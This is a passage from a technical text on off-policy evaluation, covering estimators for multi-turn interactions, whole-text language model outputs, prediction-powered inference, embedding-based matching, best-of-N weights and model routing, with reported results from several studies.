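Some interactions, such as daily use of a health app, have no natural last step. Analysts then usually discount the future, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. Even with discounting, the history-based estimator can have infinite variance. With γ = 0.95 and a second moment of 1.2 per step, each step adds 0.95² × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much variance as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the efficiency bound is infinite in such cases, so no regular estimator can avoid the problem without stronger assumptions.

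If the process is Markov and follows the same rules at every step, a single ratio can compare how often the two policies visit each context over the long run. One user's hundredth day is then informative about another user's first. If the starting point's influence also fades quickly enough and the ratio is bounded, the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of steps instead of the number of episodes. A thousand users followed for 100 days would count as 100,000 observations, and even one very long episode can be enough.

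### When the context is only a summary

Whether a conversation has the Markov property depends on what the analyst records as the context. A summary such as "the message is clear" may leave out something that still affects the outcome. For example, if clarifying questions irritate users, who then give up more easily, the context also needs to record whether the assistant asked any.

| Second message | Worked answers that succeed after a question | After a guess | Average in the log |
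|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 85% | 79% |
| Unclear | 30% | 45% | 44% |

The target policy always asks a question, so its value is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. An estimator that uses only message clarity relies on the averages in the last column and converges to 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.72. With 10,000 conversations, its standard error is about 0.008, so the confidence interval excludes the true value by a wide margin. Double robustness does not help, because the value function and the frequency ratio are both defined on the same inadequate summary. DR with products of weights would converge to 0.62, with a standard error of 0.015.

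In this case, an analyst can detect the problem from the log by taking the worked answers to clear messages and comparing those that followed a question with those that followed a guess. In 10,000 conversations, about 800 followed a question and 1,200 followed a guess. When conversations are longer and summaries are vaguer, the past can matter in far more ways, and such comparisons have less statistical power.

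Defining the state as the full history up to the current turn avoids the bias. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) does this when training conversational agents over several turns. The Markov property then holds automatically, but it no longer lowers the bound below the history-based one, because each history can arise in only one way and the frequency ratio therefore equals the product of weights.

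Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, study an intermediate case. Their example is a health app that does not record the user's mood, which persists from day to day and affects how the user responds to prompts. They assume that the recorded and hidden variables together are Markov, that the effect of the distant past fades, and that the logging probabilities are known and depend only on what the app records. Their estimator multiplies the weights of only the last few steps. Using more steps reduces the bias from ignoring older actions but increases the variance.

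Suppose the bias falls by a factor of e for every five steps included, and each step multiplies the variance by 1.2. With N observations in total, balancing the two gives an error of about N^(−0.34), compared with N^(−0.5) when the recorded context is Markov. Hu and Wager prove that errors of order N^(−0.5) are generally impossible in this setting and that their estimator's error shrinks at the best possible rate. The estimator estimates a long-run average reward, so it suits an app that people use for months better than a five-turn conversation.

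### Applications to coaching, intensive care and agents

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) evaluated policies for a health coach built on a language model. Seven students had 23 sessions with it, which produced 350 turns, 280 of them rated. The policies determined which tool to use, if any, and whether to reply concisely or in detail. Ozolcer and Bae estimated the logging probabilities, capped the weights at 50, and used DR to estimate user satisfaction and self-normalised IPS to estimate tool outcomes and engagement.

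| Policy | Tool outcomes and engagement | Satisfaction (standardised) | Weighted total and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |

Always using a tool had the highest total score of the four policies compared, although it scored lower than never using one on both separate measures. The total gives tool outcomes more weight for users with high health literacy, so the ranking depends on that weighting. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. The seven users were divided into four groups, so this result could reflect one or two people.

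The study weights each turn separately and conditions on a summary of the conversation, so its estimate has the same limitation as the 0.56 estimate in the two-turn example. Ozolcer and Bae say they do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value. This limitation could matter here because average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, and a policy that used tools constantly might change how long users stayed or what they asked next.

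In intensive care, researchers cannot try an untested policy on patients, so they use multi-step estimators on hospital records. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) evaluates treatment policies with DR and with weights self-normalised at each decision. *DeepEN* (2025), which recommends tube feeding, fits a separate value function for each policy and averages the DR estimates over the clinicians' recorded treatment sequences. It then converts the estimated values into outcomes such as mortality, using the relationship between value and outcome under the clinicians' policy. If a new feeding policy changed that relationship, the predicted mortality could be wrong even if the DR estimate were right.

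In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid products of weights when evaluating agents that browse websites or write code. They train a simulator on logged episodes and let the new agent act in it. On a shopping site, for instance, the simulator generates a page, the agent chooses a link or a search, and the simulator generates the next page. They report that this method ranks agents more reliably than standard estimators, including DR.

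The method is a form of direct method, so errors in the simulator become bias. It also favours simulated observations that fit the new agent's likely later actions. This can add further bias, because in the real environment the next page depends only on what has happened so far. DR could use such a simulator as its value function and correct it with logged residuals, but the correction would require the logging policy's probabilities, which Liu and colleagues treat as unknown. It would also bring back the product of weights over every turn.

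## Language models, whose actions are whole texts

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is a product of hundreds of factors. If the action is the full text, the importance weight is also a product, as it is for a multi-turn conversation, but with a factor for every token instead of every turn. These weights vary so much that the doubly robust (DR) estimator is rarely practical in this form, even when the two models are similar. An analyst can instead weight features of the text or match replies with similar meanings, but both methods require assumptions about the rewards or the reward model's errors. Best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, is an exception because its weights can be estimated without bias and without knowing the probability of any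 text.

### Why weights on whole texts fail

Suppose that at every token the logging model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the target model picks one of them 57% of the time. The second moment of each factor is then about 1.02. Over 300 tokens, the second moment of the weight grows to about 340, so a log of 10,000 replies has an effective sample size of about 30. If the target model picked that word 61% of the time, the second moment would exceed a million.

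The weights may also be unavailable or wrong. Many companies offer their models through interfaces that return text without its probability. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) obtained probabilities by feeding logged replies back to the models token by token. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. One of their target policies was a clone of the logging model, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log, but it was 26%. If the errors in the logarithm of the weight are roughly normal, a standard deviation of only 1.2 over a whole reply is enough to cause this.

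Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%. But IPS with the smoothed weights ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. They attribute this to poor coverage. For the policies that differed meaningfully from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of logged replies fell in the region that contained 90% of the target model's own replies. A more direct drawback of smoothing is that it keeps every policy's estimate fairly close to the logging model's own average, since an effective sample size above 80% means that the weights have a variance below 0.25.

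### Prediction-powered inference

Unlike most policies in off-policy evaluation, a new language model can be run by anyone with access to it without exposing users to its replies. The main expense is having people grade the replies. An analyst can therefore apply the direct method without any text probabilities, by generating N fresh replies from the new model and averaging a reward model's predictions for them. The reward model is often another language model acting as a judge.

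Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects this average with n human-labelled replies:

V̂_PPI = (1/N) Σ_j q̂(x̃_j, ã_j) + (1/n) Σ_i (r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i))

where the tildes mark the fresh replies. This is the DR estimator with every weight equal to 1, which is correct if the labelled replies also came from the target model. Landesberg and Narayan treat that case as a missing-data problem. The probability that a reply gets a human label takes the place of the propensity, and the evaluator sets it. With uniform labelling, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound under the usual conditions. If the evaluator labels some kinds of replies more often, each residual must be divided by its probability of being labelled.

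In their benchmark, labeling 5% of the replies was enough to rank 99% of policy pairs correctly, and it reduced costs by a factor of 14. Intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the results show how well a cheap judge can stand in for a stronger model. Adding importance-weighted residuals from the log, as DR does, did not help. Averaged over all settings, DR ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the direct method with a calibrated judge.

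Often the human labels belong to an older model's replies. The expected value of the estimate is then E_π[q̂] + E_π0[r − q̂], whereas the true value is E_π[q̂] + E_π[r − q̂]. Subtracting gives

Bias = E_π0[r − q̂] − E_π[r − q̂]

The estimate is biased unless the judge's average error is the same for both models. Suppose that the support assistant's judge overrates elaborate replies by 0.10 and is right on average about plain ones. The old model writes elaborate replies 30% of the time and the new model 80% of the time. The judge gives the new model an average of 0.78, which is 0.08 too high, but its average error on the old model's replies is 0.03. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that 0.03 and gives 0.75 instead of the true 0.70, no matter how many old replies people label.

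Landesberg and Narayan test for this problem by collecting a few labels for each new policy and checking whether the judge's mean error is zero. Their calibrated judge passed for three policies but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose value it overestimated by 0.31. Small errors are harder to find. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.45, a test with 100 labels would miss the assistant judge's error of 0.08 more than half the time. Those labels could also correct the estimate directly, since they come from the target model.

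### When people compare replies instead of scoring them

Logs of human feedback often record which reply a person preferred. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies lists of replies that people have re-ranked, and defines a policy's value as the probability that it agrees with the human ranking.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, derive a DR estimator for pairs. The logging model writes two replies, a1 and a2, and z is 1 if a person prefers a1 and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate how often people would prefer the target model's reply to the logging model's. If ĝ(x,a,a′) is the predicted probability that a person prefers a to a′, the score of one record is

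½ Σ_k E_{a∼π}[ĝ(x, a, a_k)] + ½ [w(x,a1) − w(x,a2)] (z − ĝ(x, a1, a2))

The first term compares fresh replies from the target model with both logged replies. The second term corrects the preference model. If a1 wins more often than predicted and the target model favours a1 more strongly than it favours a2, the estimate rises.

The estimator is consistent if either the preference model or the logging model's probabilities are correct, and it reaches the efficiency bound when both are. But its weights are still ratios of whole-text probabilities, and Xu and colleagues clip these weights in practice. They use the estimator mainly to train models, with a penalty that limits the weights by keeping the target model close to the logging model. An evaluator comparing two unrelated models has no such penalty to limit the weights.

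### Weights on features of the text

Marginalised IPS replaces the weight on an action with a weight on some of its features, e. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, developed it for recommenders with thousands of items, where e might be a product's category. The weight is

w(x,e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π0)

and the estimator averages w(x,e)·r over the log. This weight equals the average of w(x,a) over the logged actions that share the context and the features. Averaging removes variation, so the variance is never higher than that of IPS. If the only feature is whether the assistant's reply is elaborate, the weights are 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 for elaborate replies and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for plain ones. The effective sample size of a log of 10,000 replies is then about 4,600.

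Marginalised IPS is unbiased under two assumptions. The logging policy must have some chance of producing each combination of features that the target policy produces, although it need not take every action. The action must also affect the reward only through the features, which Saito and Joachims call "no direct effect". The second assumption is implausible for a feature as crude as length, since one long reply can solve the user's problem while another gets it wrong.

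If an action does have a direct effect on the reward, the bias depends on how much rewards differ between actions with the same features and on how much those actions' original weights differ. More detailed features reduce this bias but make the weights large again. In a simulation with 1,000 actions and 20 yes-or-no features that all affected the reward, marginalised IPS was most accurate with four of the features left out.

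With 10,000 records, IPS had 1.4 times the mean squared error of marginalised IPS when there were 10 actions and 12.4 times when there were 5,000. On clothing recommendations from the Open Bandit Dataset, marginalised IPS beat IPS in about 80% of resamples when an automatic rule selected the features, but performed about the same as IPS without the rule. None of these tests used free text, which has vastly more than 5,000 possible actions.

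*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the features from the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model, so nobody has to choose them by hand. In its experiments, these learned features improved on predefined ones. However, a reward model trained on an old language model's replies may not represent new kinds of mistakes.

In another successor, *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) add a reward model to the estimator. They show that their version is unbiased under weaker assumptions than marginalised IPS and has lower variance. If we put feature weights into the ordinary DR formula, the bias formula given earlier for shrunken weights shows that the estimate is unbiased when the reward model makes the same error on all texts that share a context and features, even if their rewards differ.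 In the assistant example, the feature weights turn the residuals of the old model's elaborate replies into a correction of 0.3 × 2.67 × (−0.10) = −0.08, which reduces the estimate from 0.78 to 0.70. But if the judge overrated the new model's elaborate replies by 0.15 instead of 0.10, the correction would still be −0.08 when it should be −0.12.

With a few discrete features, the analyst can estimate their frequencies with an error of order 1/√n. The value estimate is then root-n normal if the assumption about the features holds. With a detailed embedding, the analyst has to fit a flexible model of the ratio, and the product-rate condition applies again.

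### Matching replies by meaning

In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) start with n human-labelled replies from the logging model and N unlabelled replies from the target model, and use no density ratios.

1. Score all the replies with a judge.
2. Convert each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Choose non-negative weights ω_i for the labelled replies, adding up to 1, that make the weighted labelled replies as close as possible to the target model's replies.
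4. Estimate the policy value as V̂ = (1/N) Σ_j q̂(x̃_j, ã_j) + Σ_i ω_i (r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i)).

Step 3 measures closeness by optimal transport, which is the least total distance that weight must move to turn one collection of points into the other. Because the analyst can choose the ω_i freely, the exact solution assigns each target reply's share of 1/N to the nearest labelled reply. If a labelled reply is the nearest one for 30 of 1,000 target replies, its weight is 0.03. OTROPE therefore corrects the judge's score for each target reply by the judge's error on the most similar labelled reply. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads each share over several nearby labelled replies and makes the computation easier.

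The method assumes that the labelled replies cover the same region of the embedding space as the target model's replies, and that the judge's error varies smoothly within that region. Smoothness could fail for mathematics, for example, if the embedding puts a correct solution next to one with a wrong sign and the judge misses the mistake.

Xiang and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order

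N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d0) + N^(−1/d)

where d is the dimension of the embedding and d0 is roughly the number of dimensions in which the labelled replies actually vary. They estimate d0 at 24 to 29 for their data. Halving n^(−1/24) takes 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many labels, whereas halving an error of order 1/√n takes four times as many. The rate is slow because even the nearest labelled reply is some distance away when replies differ in so many ways. This is an upper bound, and the actual error can be much smaller if the judge's errors vary little. But OTROPE gives up root-n normality, and the theory provides no confidence interval.

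OTROPE also has a form of double robustness. If the judge's largest error on any reply shrinks to zero, the estimate converges to V for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. Unlike in DR, approximately correct weights do not make the bound smaller, because it depends only on the judge's error.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The policy value was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the target model's reply to an opponent's. The judge was a trained combination of five small language models. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten repetitions with 1,400 or 1,600 labels. PPI is prediction-powered inference, and PPI++ is a variant that adjusts how heavily the estimate relies on the judge.

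| Estimator | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| DR | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| PPI | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| PPI++ | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

PPI++ did badly on Chatbot Arena, probably because its estimate moves towards the average label of the logged replies when it relies less on the judge. Those replies came from Koala-13B, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

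OTROPE had the lowest error in every column, but its advantage is less certain than the table suggests. IPS and DR used ratios estimated by a classifier because the models' likelihoods were unavailable, so the comparison does not show how DR would perform with recorded propensities. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, OTROPE's errors had a standard deviation of 0.077 across the ten repetitions, so its lead of 0.022 over DR could easily be chance. Overlap was also poor on RewardBench 2, where the typical target reply was nearly six times as far from the nearest labelled reply as from the nearest other target reply. On Chatbot Arena, the two distances were about equal.

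The results also depend on how the analyst compresses the embeddings. The main experiments reduced them to 128 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, only slightly below the 0.081 for DR and 0.080 for PPI. Its error for GPT-4 stayed at 0.049. Calculating these errors requires the true values, so an analyst without them could not use the errors to choose a setting.

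### Exact weights for best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N independent replies to a prompt and a score function selects the highest-scoring one. A company that has logged single replies with user feedback might want to know how much better users would do with the best of eight. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights for this comparison depend only on how a reply's score ranks among those of the model's other possible replies.

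Let F be the probability that a fresh reply to the same prompt scores no higher than the logged reply a, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If all replies have different scores, the best of N replies is a when all N score no higher than a but not all of them score strictly lower. The probability of this is F^N − (F⁻)^N. The probability that the model writes a in a single attempt is F − F⁻. The importance weight is therefore

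w_N(x,a) = (F^N − (F⁻)^N) / (F − F⁻)

The same long reply hardly ever occurs twice, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and the weight is close to N·F^(N−1). With N = 8, a reply at the median has a weight of 0.06, one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8, and no reply can have a weight above 8. These figures don't depend on the reply's length. For large N, the second moment of the weights is about N/2, so doubling N roughly halves the effective sample size.

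To estimate the ranks, the analyst generates M extra replies to each logged prompt and scores them. Replacing F with the observed share of lower scores would cause some bias, because the weight is not a linear function of F. Schweisthal and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of N − 1 extra replies that the logged reply would beat. If N is 4 and the logged reply beats 8 of 10 extra replies, it beats 56 of the 120 possible groups of three. The estimated weight is 4 × 56/120 = 1.87, whereas the simpler calculation gives 4 × 0.8³ = 2.05. The extra replies also provide the direct-method term, which is the reward model's prediction for the winner, averaged over all groups of N replies. The same M replies can be used for every value of N up to M + 1.

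The resulting estimator, BoN-DR, is root-n asymptotically normal for any fixed M of at least N − 1, even if the reward model is wrong. It reaches the efficiency bound if M grows and the reward model converges to the truth. The score function and reward model must come from separate data. BoN-DR needs no product-rate condition because its estimated weights are correct on average, so their errors average out as the log grows. In OTROPE, by contrast, the distance between a target reply and its neighbour can cause the same kind of error across records.

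This guarantee applies to a fixed N and a large log. Schweisthal and colleagues tested BoN-DR on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 3,973 logged prompts and one revealed reward per prompt, which was 1 for a correct answer. They used three small language models and two score models, OASST and Skywork. The table shows root mean squared errors for N = 256 over 500 repetitions, and how often DR's nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

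| Language model | Score model | Direct method | IPS | BoN-DR | Coverage of BoN-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | OASST | 0.097 | 0.156 | 0.102 | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OASST | 0.029 | 0.179 | 0.079 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | OASST | 0.018 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Skywork | 0.041 | 0.172 | 0.064 | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 0.013 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Skywork | 0.015 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 78% |

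BoN-DR was more accurate than IPS in all six cases, but the direct method had the lowest error in all of them. The direct method's error was almost entirely bias, and its intervals never contained the true value when N was 4 or more. BoN-DR was nearly unbiased, but at N = 256 its effective sample size was only about 25, so the normal approximation was poor and the intervals were too narrow. For most smaller values of N, its coverage was close to 95%.

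### Choosing how many replies to sample

Generating more replies can make the selected one worse, because the score is only a proxy for correctness and its errors matter more as N grows. For Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST score, accuracy on held-out problems was highest with a single reply and 1.5 percentage points lower with 256. Schweisthal and colleagues considered nine values of N, from 1 to 256. Choosing the value with the highest BoN-DR estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of repetitions, because the estimates for large N were noisy enough to be the highest by chance.

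Their safer rule uses lower confidence bounds that hold for all candidate values of N at once. For each record, it subtracts the DR score for N = 1 from the score for each larger N. It then multiplies each record's deviations from the mean differences by a random number, the same for every N, averages the results over records, and takes the largest standardised average. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima instead of the usual one-sided cut-off of 1.64. The rule chooses the N with the highest lower bound, or a single reply if no bound is above zero.

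In large logs, this rule should choose a harmful N at most 5% of the time. In the Qwen experiment it did so 14% of the time, which is consistent with the narrow intervals at large N. With the same kind of bound from IPS, it chose a harmful N in only 1% of repetitions, because the wide IPS intervals usually led it to choose a single reply. That caution loses accuracy when the score is good. For Gemma-2-2B with the Skywork score, the rule improved accuracy by 20.6 points with BoN-DR but only 16.2 with IPS. Choosing the N with the highest BoN-DR estimate gained 22.9 points and never did harm.

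### Choosing among models, prompts and tools

Many practical decisions about language models involve only a few options, such as which model should answer a request or which prompt template to use. The action is then the choice of option, and the text is part of what follows from it. Suppose a router sends request x to model m with probability π0(m|x), and the model then writes text y with probability p_m(y|x). A new router changes only the first probability, so

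π(m|x) p_m(y|x) / [π0(m|x) p_m(y|x)] = π(m|x)/π0(m|x)

When the old and new policies differ only in which model they send a request to, the probability of the text cancels from the importance weight. If the old router sent a random 20% of hard requests to a large model and the new one sends all of them, each logged reply from the large model to a hard request has a weight of 5, whatever its length. Standard DR applies if the log contains the routing probabilities and the models have not changed. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest that logs may still be enough to evaluate tool choices and short outputs.

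A related problem is finding the best of many models on a fixed benchmark without running every model on every question. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, predict the missing results from patterns in how models perform on similar questions, then correct these predictions with DR. Their method picks each new question at random from those the model has not yet answered, so the sampling probability is known.

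For example, suppose a model has answered 200 of 1,000 questions, 130 of them correctly, and the predicted chance of success on each remaining question is 60%. If it answers the next question correctly, that step's estimate is (130 + 480 + 800 × 0.4)/1,000 = 0.93. If it answers incorrectly, the estimate is (130 + 480 − 800 × 0.6)/1,000 = 0.13. If the model would get half of the remaining questions right, these two results average 0.53, its true accuracy, even though the predictions were too high. The method averages such noisy estimates over many steps and gives finite-sample intervals that remain valid when the predictions are poor. In tests on six benchmarks, it needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard adaptive method to identify the best model 95% of the time.
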